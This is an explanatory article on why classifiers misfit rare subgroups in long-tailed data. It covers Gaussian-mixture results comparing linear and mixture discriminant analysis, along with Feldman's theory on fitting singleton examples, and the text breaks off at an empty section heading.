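# Rare subgroups in long-tailed data: why simple models misfit them and what theory says about minority error

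## Three reasons why a small group can have a high error

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "bird" or "frog" for a photograph. A training algorithm derives the rule from correctly labeled examples, usually by minimizing its average error on them. Developers then judge the classifier by its average error on new examples. But most datasets mix a few common kinds of example with many rare kinds, and a classifier with a low average error can be wrong on nearly all examples of a rare kind. As Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, the rare kind is often the one that matters in medicine, because serious diseases tend to be less common than mild ones.

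### Rare subgroups and minority classes

A subgroup is a cluster of similar examples within a class, whether or not anyone has labelled it. Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) give two examples in *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures*. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, most 3s look much alike, but a few could pass for 7s. In a collection of film reviews, most negative sentences consist largely of negative phrases, but one contains "tremendous promise" and "monumental achievement" before "inept filmmaking". The unusual 3s and the negative sentences full of praise are rare subgroups because each makes up a small share of its class, though the class itself may be as large as any other.

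A minority class is a whole label with far fewer examples than the other label or labels. Weiss's *Mining with Rarity* cites a set of 937 satellite images, of which only 41 contain oil slicks.

People often confuse rare subgroups with minority classes, partly because the vocabulary overlaps. Researchers define a "subpopulation" by its label, by some other attribute or by both (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Change is Hard*), while "long-tailed classification" has usually meant only uneven class sizes. Yet when Tang, Tao and colleagues equalised the classes of an annotated photograph collection, the attributes inside each class were still long-tailed (2022, *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*). The same images can also belong to either category, depending on the labels. Feldman (2019, *Does Learning Require Memorization?*) notes that bird species are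 separate labels in a fine-grained dataset but all count as "bird" in a coarse one, so a rare species is a minority class in the first and a rare subgroup in the second.

A developer can count the labels, see that one is scarce and give it more weight, but can't do this for a hidden subgroup that has no label of its own. This is why Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, treat a rare subclass within balanced labels as the harder case.

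Rare subgroups matter because a long-tailed distribution has many of them, and together they hold a substantial share of the data. The usual model is the Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 1,000 subgroups, the largest holds about 13% of the data and the ten largest hold 39%. The 900 smallest together hold 31%, although each holds less than 0.14%. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, the rarest subgroup would appear about once.

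### What an average leaves out

Suppose a subgroup makes up 5% of the data. A classifier that gets all of it wrong and everything else right has an overall accuracy of 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%. With the same weights, raising accuracy on the other 95% of the data by one percentage point increases overall accuracy as much as raising accuracy on the subgroup by 19 points.

The common remedy for classes of uneven size is to report the balanced error, which averages the classes' error rates with equal weight. That helps a minority class but does little for a rare subgroup inside it. In *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts*, Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a classifier recognises 95% of the majority class. In the minority class, it recognises 95% of a large subgroup, which makes up nine tenths of the class,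 and 10% of a small one. Recall for the minority class, the share of its members that the classifier recognises, is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865. Balanced accuracy is about 91%, even though the classifier misses 90% of the small subgroup. If the two subgroups had equal weight, minority recall would be 0.525.

Real models show the same pattern. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to spot enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, and it reached an accuracy of 0.87 on 22,281 test images. A clustering algorithm then sorted those images into 15 subgroups, whose accuracies ran from 0.61 to 0.92. Accuracy was a poor guide even within a subgroup. One that consisted largely of men with a high body-mass index had an accuracy of 0.89, slightly better than the whole, but the model found only about one in ten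 of its enlarged hearts. (The estimate is rough, give or take ten percentage points.)

A small group can be easier for a model than a large one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a model that flags abnormal X-rays of limbs and joints, and scored it by AUC, the chance that a random abnormal image gets a higher score than a random normal one. Images with metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, yet the model's AUC was 0.98 on them, against 0.91 overall. Degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases and had an AUC of 0.76, which the researchers attributed to faint visual signs and unreliable labels. So to explain a small group's high error by its rarity, we need to say how rarity raises the error. It can do so in three ways: through the objective, the model's capacity and the number of examples.

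### The objective: an average that trades the minority away

The clearest example involves no training. It uses a Gaussian mixture, a distribution made of several bell-shaped clusters, each with a given share of the data. This one has two clusters on a line, one per class, each with a standard deviation of 1. The majority class has its mean at −1 and is nine times as large as the minority class, which has its mean at +1.

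The cut-off on this line with the lowest average error is x = ln 9 / 2 ≈ 1.10. At any point x, the minority's bell curve is e^(2x) times as high as the majority's, but the majority has nine times as many members, so a point is more likely to belong to the minority only where e^(2x) exceeds 9. This cut-off lies beyond the minority's own mean, so more than half of the minority falls on the wrong side of it.

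The exact shares come from the normal distribution function Φ. For any number z, Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Thus Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16. Write Δ for the distance between the two means in standard deviations and η for the ratio of the class sizes. With the means at −Δ/2 and +Δ/2, the same comparison of heights puts the cut-off at ln η/Δ. Measuring from each mean to that cut-off gives

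- minority error = Φ(−Δ/2 + ln η/Δ)
- majority error = Φ(−Δ/2 − ln η/Δ)

*A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué, 2026) derives these formulas with an extra factor for the ratio of training examples to features. That factor does not apply here because the cut-off comes from the true distribution and nothing is estimated. For Δ = 2 and η = 9, the minority error is Φ(0.099), or about 54%, and the majority error is Φ(−2.099), or about 1.8%.

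When the classes are the same size, ln η is zero and both errors reduce to Φ(−Δ/2), the standard result that *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (2023) uses as its benchmark. The table compares the two cases at several separations.

| Separation Δ | Error of each class, equal sizes | Minority error, 9 to 1 | Majority error, 9 to 1 | Average error, 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
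| 1 | 30.9% | 95.5% | 0.3% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 53.9% | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 22.1% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 7.3% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Imbalance lowers the average error but raises the minority's error. At Δ = 2, the lowest possible average error falls from 15.9% to 7.0% as the ratio goes from 1 to 9. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué state that this average rises with imbalance, but their own formulas give the opposite once each class's error is weighted by its size. The increase in the minority's error also depends heavily on how much the classes overlap. At Δ = 4, a ratio of 9 to 1 raises it by five percentage points. At Δ = 1, the best rule rarely predicts the minority class, and its average error of 9.9% is barely below the 10% that comes from calling everything majority.

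More data from the same source or a more flexible model would not change the 54%, because no rule has a lower average error. Minimising the worst-group error, the highest error among the groups considered, would lower the 54%. The cut-off would then sit halfway between the means, and both classes would have an error of 15.9%. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) calls this floor "inherent hardness", the worst-group error that no classifier can avoid because the groups resemble each other. About 16 points of the 54% are inherent hardness, and the other 38 come from minimising the average. Removing those 38 points would raise the average error from 7.0% to 15.9%.

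A classifier can also lower its average error by getting rare subgroups wrong. Sohoni and colleagues constructed a case with one common and one rare subgroup in each class, and used linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the sum with a threshold. When the classifier is trained to minimize average error, its accuracy on the worst subgroup approaches zero as the rare subgroups' share of the data shrinks towards zero. When the same kind of classifier is trained to minimize error on its worst subgroup, that accuracy approaches 100%, which shows that a good linear rule exists but training on average error does not select it.

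### Capacity: a boundary the model cannot draw

Sometimes the model cannot represent a good rule. A model's capacity is the variety of labellings it can fit, and a linear classifier has low capacity. Its boundary is a straight line in two dimensions and a single cut-off in one dimension.

Suppose a model scores each sentence in the film reviews by counting its positive phrases and subtracting its negative ones. Typical negative reviews score low, and positive reviews score above zero. If the rare negative reviews full of praise score higher still, as in the three-cluster model of Bolatov and colleagues, then negative reviews lie at both ends of the scale and positive ones in the middle. A rule with one cut-off will then misclassify some reviews, even if the clusters are far apart and the number of examples is unlimited. A model with two cut-offs can separate the two classes.

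The objective again determines which group the model fails on. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) illustrates this with university admissions. Applicants from a majority population hire tutors, take the SAT several times and report only their best score, so a given score predicts something different for them than for the minority. A single rule that ignores group membership and cannot fit both relationships will fit the majority's, because the majority contributes more to the total error. Both limited capacity and the objective contribute to this failure. Giving the minority more weight moves the failure to other applicants, whereas a richer model can remove it, although it would not have helped in the two-Gaussian example.

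### Sample size: too few examples to locate the group

The distribution was known in the two-Gaussian example, but in practice a training algorithm has to infer where each group lies from examples, and a rare group has few. Feldman regards this as the main obstacle to accurate learning, ahead of label noise, because the algorithm may be unable to predict a subgroup's label until the training set contains at least one example from it. A long-tailed dataset always contains some singletons, which are the only examples of their subgroups.

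A group's error depends on its number of examples as well as its share of the data. Weiss distinguishes relative rarity (a small share) from absolute rarity (few examples). A group with 1% of the data has ten examples in a dataset of one thousand and 100,000 in a dataset of ten million. In the first case, an estimate of the group's average on any feature is off by roughly a third of a standard deviation (1/√10), and in the second by about 0.3% of one. Collecting more data can therefore fix absolute rarity without changing the shares, but it doesn't affect the trade-off in the two-Gaussian example, which depends only on the shares.

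With few examples, it is also hard to tell a real subgroup from a coincidence. Suppose two classes are equally common and a candidate rule covers only a few training examples, all from one class. If the labels were random, seven examples would all belong to a given class with probability 1/2⁷, or 0.8%, so a rule needs at least seven to pass a significance test at the 99% level. An algorithm that discards every rule that fails this test will also discard genuine subgroups with fewer than seven examples, but one that keeps every rule will keep some based on mislabelled examples. Weiss adds that label errors do more harm to rare groups, because a couple of wrong labels can stop a classifier from learning a small region but have little effect on a large one.

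### Telling the causes apart

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's expected error into noise, bias and variance, which come close to these causes. Noise is the group's error under the rule with the lowest average error, given the available features. Bias is the part due to a model that is not flexible enough for the group, and variance is the part due to which examples happened to be in the training set. The match is imperfect for the objective, because this definition counts the whole 54% error in the two-Gaussian example as noise, although a different cut-off would remove most of it.

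Their decomposition suggests a test. A group's error tends to follow a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of training examples and α, β and δ are constants fitted to the group. More data shrinks the first term but not δ, which points to the model, the features or the objective. Chen and colleagues warn that δ is hard to estimate at realistic sample sizes because the first term still dominates.

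A high minority error can therefore come from underfitting, where the model fits even its training examples poorly, or from overfitting, where it fits them far better than new ones. The same network may do both at different times. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) tracked neural networks through training and found that, on most of the imbalanced datasets, the share of minority training examples classified correctly first dropped to zero and recovered only after the networks had learned the majority. *Using Set Learning to Improve Set-Valued Classifiers on Long-tailed Data* (2026) found the opposite failure when it sampled all classes equally, which repeated the few minority examples many times. Performance on the majority classes kept improving, while on the minority classes it stalled early and then declined. The paper attributes this decline to overfitting,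 which is consistent with the lack of such a decline when a closely related method used random sampling. The first remedy for underfitting is longer training or a larger model, but either can make overfitting worse.

The evidence comes from theory, controlled experiments and observation of trained models. Theory can isolate a cause exactly, but in distributions far tidier than photographs or text. Observation uses real data, but the possible causes are hard to separate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and found an AUC of 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 for those who did not. Patients without a drain were only 20% of the cases, but their X-rays also lacked a conspicuous sign of the diagnosis, the drain itself, so the gap alone cannot show how much of it is due to rarity. Controlled experiments change one thing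 at a time, and their results are sometimes unexpected. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), giving under-represented subgroups a larger share of the training data did not reliably improve accuracy on them.

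## Theory: three Gaussian clusters that no linear rule can fit

Bolatov and colleagues modeled the film-review example, in which positive reviews lie between the typical and the rare negative ones, as a Gaussian mixture simple enough to work out each group's error by hand. A classifier with two cut-offs can avoid most of the errors a linear classifier makes on the rare subgroup, unless the subgroup is so rare that even the rule with the lowest average error misclassifies most of it.

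### The mixture

Each example has d features. Half of the examples are positive and form one Gaussian cluster around a point μ. The other half are negative and form two clusters: a share p > 1/2 of them lies around −μ, and the remaining 1 − p lies around 3μ. The three centres are on a straight line with the positives in the middle, and neighbouring centres are 2‖μ‖ apart, where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ. All three clusters have the same standard deviation σ in every direction.

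Apart from estimation error, the results depend only on the share p and the ratio s = ‖μ‖/σ, which is half the distance between neighbouring centres in standard deviations. In the paper's default case, s = 2 and p = 0.9. The common negatives are then centred at −2 standard deviations along the line, the positives at 2 and the rare negatives at 6. The rare negatives make up 10% of their class and 5% of all examples.

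A cut-off halfway between two neighbouring clusters puts just 2.3% of each on the wrong side, so the rare subgroup is harder to recognise than the common one only because it is rare and lies on the far side of the positives.

### One Gaussian per class

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) fits one Gaussian to each class, assumes that both have the same spread, and assigns an example to the class whose Gaussian is higher at that point. With classes of equal size and a round spread, this means choosing the class with the nearer mean. (The general formula, which Fox (2013) reproduces from a standard textbook, has an extra term for the ratio of the class sizes. Here that term is zero.)

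The mean of the negatives is a weighted average of their two centres, p(−μ) + (1 − p)(3μ) = (3 − 4p)μ. The LDA boundary crosses the line halfway between this point and μ, at (2 − 2p)μ. Each group's error follows from the distance between its own centre and the boundary:

- positives: Φ(−(2p − 1)s)
- common negatives: Φ(−(3 − 2p)s)
- rare negatives: Φ((2p + 1)s)

The last argument is positive because the rare negatives' centre lies on the wrong side of the boundary. The overall error is the average of the three errors, weighted by ½, p/2 and (1 − p)/2.

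In the default case the boundary is at 0.2μ, or 0.4 standard deviations from the origin. LDA misclassifies 5.5% of the positives, 0.8% of the common negatives, and all but about one in 100 million of the rare negatives. Its overall error is 8.1%, of which the rare subgroup accounts for five percentage points.

The rare subgroup also raises the error on the positives. Without it, the boundary would lie at the origin and both classes would have an error of 2.3%. The rare negatives pull their class's mean from −μ to −0.6μ, which moves the boundary towards the positives and more than doubles their error. This shift does essentially nothing to reduce the rare subgroup's own error. The single cut-off with the lowest average error lies just below the origin and has an overall error of 7.2%, so roughly one of LDA's 8.1 points comes from how it picks its line, and no other line would remove the rest.

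### Two boundaries

Hastie and Tibshirani (1996) introduced mixture discriminant analysis (MDA), which fits several Gaussians to each class, for classes whose examples form clusters. Bolatov and colleagues use a version with one Gaussian for the positives and two for the negatives. It predicts "positive" only where the positive cluster's curve, weighted by its share of the data, is at least as high as each of the two weighted negative curves. That gives a lower and an upper cut-off, in standard deviations along the line:

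- lower: ln p/(2s)
- upper: 2s − ln(1 − p)/(2s)

Strictly, the rule with the lowest average error compares the positive curve with the sum of the two negative curves. But in the default case the negative clusters are eight standard deviations apart, so the two rules are practically identical.

With s = 2 and p = 0.9, the cut-offs are −0.03 and 4.58. The rule misclassifies 2.6% of the positives, 2.4% of the common negatives and 7.7% of the rare negatives, for an overall error of 2.8%.

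The rare subgroup still does worst because the upper cut-off lies past the halfway point, 4, towards the rare cluster. The trade-off is the same as in the two-Gaussian example, and the rare subgroup's error, Φ(−s − ln(1 − p)/(2s)), is the earlier formula for minority error with Δ = 2s and η = 1/(1 − p), the ratio of positives to rare negatives. As the subgroup shrinks, the upper cut-off moves outwards, and it reaches the rare cluster's centre, at 3s, when 1 − p = e^(−2s²). For s = 2 that is e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. When the subgroup is this rare or rarer, the best rule misses at least half of it.

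| Rare subgroup's share of its class | Overall error, LDA | Overall error, best rule | Rare subgroup's error, LDA | Rare subgroup's error, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.11% | 2.79% | ~100% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 2.77% | 2.40% | ~100% | 19.8% |
| 0.1% | 2.32% | 2.30% | ~100% | 39.2% |
| 0.034% (e^(−8)) | 2.29% | 2.28% | ~100% | 50.0% |

When the subgroup makes up 0.1% of the data, the best rule correctly classifies about 60% of it and LDA none, but their overall error rates differ by only 0.02 percentage points. A developer would need a very large test set to notice the difference from average error alone.

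The mixture also lets us roughly separate the error due to limited capacity from the error due to the objective. With cut-offs at the two halfway points, the rare subgroup's error would be 2.3%. When the subgroup is 10% of its class, limited capacity accounts for about 92 of LDA's 100 percentage points of error on the subgroup, and the objective for about five. When it is 1 in 3,000, limited capacity accounts for about 50 points and the objective for about 48.

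### Why no other linear rule escapes

LDA is only one way to choose a linear boundary. Logistic regression, a support vector machine or a reweighted loss would each give a different one, but a short proof applies to all of them.

A linear rule with weights w and threshold b predicts "positive" when the score w·x exceeds b. We can scale w to length 1 without moving the boundary, as long as we scale b by the same factor. The scores of a round Gaussian cluster are then also Gaussian, with standard deviation σ and mean w·(the cluster's centre). Writing a for w·μ, we get mean scores of −a for the common negatives, a for the positives and 3a for the rare negatives.

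Suppose a ≥ 0, so that the rule puts the positives on the +μ side. The positives' error is the share of them that score below b, which is Φ((b − a)/σ). The rare subgroup's accuracy is the share of rare negatives that score below b, which is Φ((b − 3a)/σ). Because 3a ≥ a, the rare subgroup's accuracy cannot exceed the positives' error. For example, a rule that classifies 30% of the rare subgroup correctly must misclassify at least 30% of the positives.

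This puts a floor under the overall error. If the positives' error is e, the rare subgroup's error is at least 1 − e, and the overall error is at least

½[e + (1 − p)(1 − e)] = ½[(1 − p) + pe],

which is never below (1 − p)/2. In the default case the floor is 5%.

If a is negative, the common negatives, on the −μ side, have the highest mean score, followed by the positives and then the rare negatives. Because the rule calls low scores negative, the same comparison shows that its accuracy on the common negatives cannot exceed its error on the positives. The overall error is therefore at least p/2, or 45% in the default case. Such a rule can still classify the rare negatives well. Calling everything below 4.58 positive misclassifies only 7.7% of them, but practically all of the common negatives.

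If the positives have an error of e, one of the negative clusters has an error of at least 1 − e, whichever way the rule points. These cannot both be below 50%, so every linear rule has a worst-group error of at least 50%. Giving the rare subgroup more weight in training changes which group fails. The two halfway cut-offs, by contrast, keep every group's error below 5%.

The proof holds for any w and b, regardless of the number of features or training examples. With more features than training examples, a linear rule can fit all of its training labels, including those of the rare negatives, but the bound still holds because it applies to new examples. High-dimensional linear rules can learn rare subgroups only when the clusters are arranged differently.

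### The lemmas and theorems

Bolatov and colleagues prove narrower results, for LDA and MDA rules that estimate μ from n training examples but use the true values of σ and p. Their Lemma 1 gives LDA's expected error as the three-term sum above plus an estimation error of order √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. As the clusters move apart, the errors on the positives and the common negatives vanish, leaving (1 − p)/2, which is also the lower bound on the error of any linear rule.

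Lemma 2 gives an upper bound for MDA. With the estimation error left out, the bound should read

½[Φ(−s + ln p/(2s)) + Φ(−s + ln(1 − p)/(2s)) + p·Φ(−s − ln p/(2s)) + (1 − p)·Φ(−s − ln(1 − p)/(2s))].

The first two terms come from positives below the lower cut-off and above the upper one. The third comes from common negatives above the lower cut-off, and the fourth from rare negatives below the upper one. All four terms vanish as s grows, so MDA's error has no floor, unlike LDA's.

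As printed, the last term has s in its denominator instead of 2s. The correct version follows from the cut-offs. A rare negative's position along the line is Gaussian with mean 3s and standard deviation 1, and the rule misclassifies it when that position is below 2s − ln(1 − p)/(2s). Subtracting the mean leaves −s − ln(1 − p)/(2s). The conference version by Bolatov and colleagues has the same mistake, though a later line of the appendix has the right denominator. In the default case, the printed formula would put the rare subgroup's error at 19.8% instead of 7.7%, and the overall error at 3.4% instead of 2.8%.

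Theorem 1 concerns the gap between the two methods. LDA's expected error exceeds MDA's by at least

(1 − p)/2 − exp(−‖μ‖²/(2σ²)),

up to estimation error. The slip does not affect this result, because its proof uses the correct formula. But the bound is loose. In the default case it equals 0.05 − 0.135, which is negative and so guarantees nothing, although the actual gap is 5.3 percentage points. With p = 0.9 the bound becomes positive only when ‖μ‖/σ exceeds about 2.45, and with a rare share of 1% it needs about 3.26. Most of the looseness enters in the last step of the proof, which replaces a normal probability with a simpler exponential. The line before that step guarantees a gap of ½[(1 − p) − (3 − 2p)Φ(−s)], or 3.6 points in the default case.

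Theorem 2 covers a training set with a shortened tail. The rare subgroup makes up a share 1/t of the negatives in training but keeps its share 1 − p in the test data. For large t, LDA's error on the subgroup stays near 100%, while the bound for MDA's error on it is approximately Φ(−s + ln t/(2s)). Because the bound depends on t only through its logarithm, MDA's error on the subgroup rises gradually as t grows. In the default case, cutting the training share from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2,000 raises the best MDA rule's error on the subgroup from 7.7% to 46% and its overall error from 2.8% to 4.5%. The same cut lowers LDA's overall error from 8.1% to 7.2%, because the rare negatives no longer pull its boundary towards the positives.

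Bolatov and colleagues point out that MDA's error bound on the subgroup stays below LDA's error until t reaches exp(8s²), or about 8 × 10¹³ for s = 2. This is true, but it makes MDA's advantage sound more durable than it is, because MDA already misses half of the subgroup at t = 3,000 and 93% at t = 1 million.

### Simulated data

Bolatov and colleagues checked the formulas on data drawn from the mixture, with 50 features, 7,000 training examples and 3,000 test examples. They varied ‖μ‖ from 2 to 6 and, separately, p from 0.5 to 1, and repeated each setting ten times. For LDA, the predicted error was mostly within the 95% confidence band around the average test error. In the default case, the training set contains about 350 rare negatives, which is enough to rule out sample size as the cause of LDA's failure on them.

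MDA's test error was significantly below the bound in Lemma 2, which the researchers attributed to its being only an upper bound. That explanation does not work for the corrected formula, which at these separations nearly equals the lowest error any classifier can achieve. A trained classifier could fall below it only by luck in the test sample. More likely, the plotted curve used the misprinted term.

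Two further checks supported the theory. In the first, the difference between test error and predicted error, divided by √(d ln n/n), stayed bounded as the training set grew, as it should if the estimation error is of that order. In the second, which used the shortened tail, the researchers varied t from 10 to 2,000 with 10,000 training examples and 20 runs, and LDA's error was always higher than MDA's. These simulations confirm the algebra, but the data came from the assumed mixture, so they cannot show that real classes look like it.

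### How much depends on the assumptions

Bolatov and colleagues placed the three centres on a straight line so that no linear rule could separate the classes. Equal spacing is convenient but not necessary, because the argument for all linear rules works whenever the positives' centre lies on the line between the two negative centres. It also extends to many negative clusters, provided that some weighted average of their centres equals the positives' centre. At least one negative cluster then has a mean score at least as high as the positives', whatever weights w the linear rule uses.

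The conclusion changes if the three clusters do not lie on a line. If the rare cluster in the default case is moved sideways by four standard deviations, a tilted linear boundary can bring every group's error down to about 19%. A linear rule that ignores the rare subgroup would still have a lower average error, 7.2%, so training to minimise average error would not select the fairer boundary. The failure would then come largely from the training objective rather than the model's capacity. When data have many informative features, a rare subgroup can differ from its neighbours in many directions, so the exact impossibility probably applies to few real subgroups.

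The assumption of equal spreads matters less. If a linear rule gets fewer than half of the positives wrong, its threshold lies below their mean score. With the positives on the +μ side, the threshold also lies below the rare subgroup's mean score, so the rule gets more than half of that subgroup wrong. This holds for symmetric bell-shaped clusters of any width, so the worst-group error is at least 50% even when the spreads differ. The tighter limit, that the rare subgroup's accuracy cannot exceed the positives' error, does require equal spreads.

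Bolatov and colleagues assume that σ and p are known, which they call unrealistic but defend as a first step. This assumption hides the problem of sample size and gives MDA a large advantage. A rule that is given the mixture's layout needs to learn only μ, which it can do from the positives alone. It could then place the rare cluster at 3μ even if the training set contained no rare examples. The theorems therefore show that a classifier needs a boundary of the right shape, but they do not support the paper's conclusion that it must memorise rare examples.

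The paper's own estimator of μ becomes inaccurate when the rare share is small. The average of all the examples is close to 2(1 − p)μ, so the estimator divides the sample average by 2(1 − p), and dividing by a small number magnifies the noise. In the default simulation setting, where σ = 1 and μ has length 2, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.4, while the average of the positives alone would be off by about 0.12. With 10,000 examples and a rare share of 1 in 2,000, the paper's estimator would be off by about 70, which makes it useless. The theorems treat p as a constant, so their √(d/n) term doesn't show this effect.

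A single rare subgroup is also a simplified version of a long tail, which may contain several. Bolatov, Legg and colleagues (2025), in *Overspecified Mixture Discriminant Analysis*, applied a clustering algorithm to the handwritten 3s in MNIST and found a main cluster surrounded by several others. A model with a separate Gaussian for each cluster requires the number of clusters, which the same paper acknowledges is usually unknown in practice. The MDA rule in the three-cluster theorems is given the correct number. Pak, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2025), in *Classifier Performance on Long-Tail Distributions*, report that classifiers with more components than the data require can also overcome the limit on linear rules.

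In this mixture, a classifier can do well without modelling the rare cluster separately. Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) fits one Gaussian per class, as LDA does, but lets each class have its own spread. In the default case, it fits the two negative clusters with a single Gaussian whose standard deviation along the line is 2.6, compared with 1 for the positives. Because the spreads differ, QDA has two cut-offs, at about 0.47 and 4.64. The rare subgroup's error is 8.6%, close to the best rule's 7.7%, and the overall error is 4.1%, about half of LDA's. The second boundary therefore provides most of the benefit here even though the model has no component for the rare cluster, whereas Bolatov and colleagues attribute MDA's advantage solely to its ability to fit that cluster.

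Real classifiers such as neural networks do not fit Gaussians to each class, and nobody can confirm that a real dataset follows this mixture. Bolatov and colleagues therefore tested their conclusion on film reviews only indirectly, by removing the training examples that a network had memorised most.

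## Theory: the cost of ignoring examples seen only once

The three-cluster theorems give the MDA rule the rare subgroup's location and label in advance. A training algorithm usually has to learn both from examples, and for many rare subgroups it has only one example, a singleton. It can either fit the singleton or treat it as noise. Feldman proved that when the distribution is long-tailed, an algorithm needs to fit its singletons to get close to the lowest possible average error, even though many of them don't help reduce it.

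### Useful and useless singletons

Feldman illustrates the problem with a distribution that has only two subgroup frequencies. With 10,000 training examples, half of the data come from 5,000 subgroups, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. The other half come from 50 million subgroups, each with a frequency of 1 in 100 million. A coin flip assigns each subgroup one of two labels, so knowing one subgroup's label doesn't help predict another's.

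The training set will contain about 6,840 singletons. About 1,840 of them come from the more common kind of subgroup, and those subgroups will supply 18% of all future examples. The other 5,000 come from the extremely rare kind, and their subgroups will supply 0.005%. An algorithm that guesses on every singleton's subgroup gets half of the future examples from these subgroups wrong, which lowers its accuracy by 9.2 percentage points. The lowest error any algorithm can reach is 34%, because 68% of future examples come from subgroups missing from the training set.

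If the algorithm could distinguish the two kinds of singleton, it could ignore the 5,000 worthless ones and lose 0.0025 points. But each singleton appears exactly once, and nothing else in the data separates the two kinds, so the algorithm has to fit all of them to be sure of fitting the 1,840 that matter. Fitting the other 5,000 does no harm in this model, because one subgroup's label doesn't affect any other subgroup.

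Feldman uses the same example to criticise standard generalisation bounds, which limit how far a model's test error can exceed its training error. A bound that ignores the subgroups' frequencies must hold even if no singleton helps the model predict new examples. A developer who chose how many examples to memorise by minimising such a bound would therefore fit no singletons.

### The price of one unfitted example

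The general model has N separate points, each standing for a whole subgroup. Each point's frequency is drawn independently at random from a list π, and the frequencies are then rescaled to add up to 1. The labels are drawn separately, from any distribution over possible labellings. The algorithm receives n labelled examples. It may also use the list and the distribution of labellings, but not the frequencies assigned to particular points. Feldman averages its error over all these random draws.

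Suppose that a point appears ℓ times in the training set. If its frequency is α, the probability of this is proportional to α^ℓ(1−α)^(n−ℓ). By Bayes' rule, the point's expected frequency, given the data, is

τ_ℓ = E[α^(ℓ+1)(1−α)^(n−ℓ)] / E[α^ℓ(1−α)^(n−ℓ)],

where E averages over the possible frequencies of a single point before any data arrive. The rest of the training set drops out of the formula. Once α is fixed, the same random process generates all the other points, with their frequencies scaled down by 1 − α, so they carry no further information about α. Every singleton therefore has the same expected frequency, τ₁.

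Feldman's Theorem 2.3 says that for any algorithm and any training set,

expected error ≥ optimum + Σ τ_ℓ × (number of points seen ℓ times that the algorithm mislabels),

where the sum runs over ℓ from 1 to n. The proof is short. A test example lands on a given point with a probability equal to that point's frequency. Because the labels and the frequencies are independent, the expected error is a sum over all N points, in which each term is the probability that the algorithm mislabels the point times the point's expected frequency. For points in the training set, these terms add up to the sum in the theorem, and an algorithm that fits every training label makes them zero. For points outside it, the best an algorithm can do is to predict the likeliest label given the labels it has seen. The error that remains is the optimum. Any other algorithm has at least this much error on the unseen points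 and pays the whole of the sum on top.

The best algorithm doesn't depend on π, since it fits every training example whatever the frequencies are. The optimum is the lowest error that any algorithm could reach with the same n examples, not the error of a perfect classifier, so even the best algorithm may have a high error when the tail is long.

### A Zipf distribution with 50,000 subgroups

Feldman calculates how much accuracy an algorithm loses by ignoring singletons when the data follow a Zipf distribution with 50,000 subgroups and there are 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n, so the subgroups they come from make up 0.17 × 0.47, or 8%, of the distribution. An algorithm that guesses on these subgroups is wrong half the time with two equally likely labels and nine times out of ten with ten, which lowers its overall accuracy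 by 4 and about 7 percentage points, respectively.

The optimal error can be calculated from the same 17%. The expected share of singletons in the training set is Σα(1−α)^(n−1), summed over all subgroups, and the expected share of future examples from unseen subgroups is Σα(1−α)^n. These are nearly equal, so about 17% of future examples come from subgroups that the algorithm has never seen. Guessing on those examples gives an overall error of 8.5% with two labels and about 15% with ten. Ignoring the singletons raises the binary error from 8.5% to about 12.5%, an increase of nearly half.

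Singletons vary widely in value. About 37% of them come from subgroups with a frequency below 0.2/n and account for only a tenth of the 8%, while the roughly 11% from subgroups with a frequency above 1/n account for 40% of it. Even the rarest subgroup in this distribution has a frequency of about 0.09/n, so fitting its one example still gains about a fifth as much as fitting an average singleton.

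### When ignoring singletons is cheap

The error added by ignoring an example seen only once, τ₁, depends on how much of the data lies in subgroups with a frequency near 1/n. Feldman's Lemma 2.6 shows that τ₁ is at least 1/(5n) times the share of the data in subgroups with frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n. This bound is a poor estimate of τ₁. In the Zipf example, that share is about 16%, so the lemma guarantees only 0.03/n, a fifteenth of the true value.

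Singletons can be numerous and still not worth fitting if no subgroup has a frequency near 1/n. Lemma 2.7 covers distributions with a gap, in which every subgroup is either extremely rare or common enough to appear many times. Suppose that n is 50,000 and that half of the data come from subgroups with frequencies below 1/(2n²). The lemma applies if every other subgroup has a frequency above about 25/n, which means about 25 or more expected examples. About half of the training set then consists of singletons. An algorithm that gets them all wrong still loses at most 1/n of accuracy, or 0.002 percentage points, because a singleton almost certainly comes from a subgroup that will never appear again.

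We therefore can't tell from the number of singletons alone whether they are worth fitting. The reason to fit them is that some may come from subgroups in the middle of the tail, which are common enough to matter but rare enough to appear only once. These subgroups have frequencies near 1/n, so they are rarer in larger datasets.

### Fitting a label and memorising it

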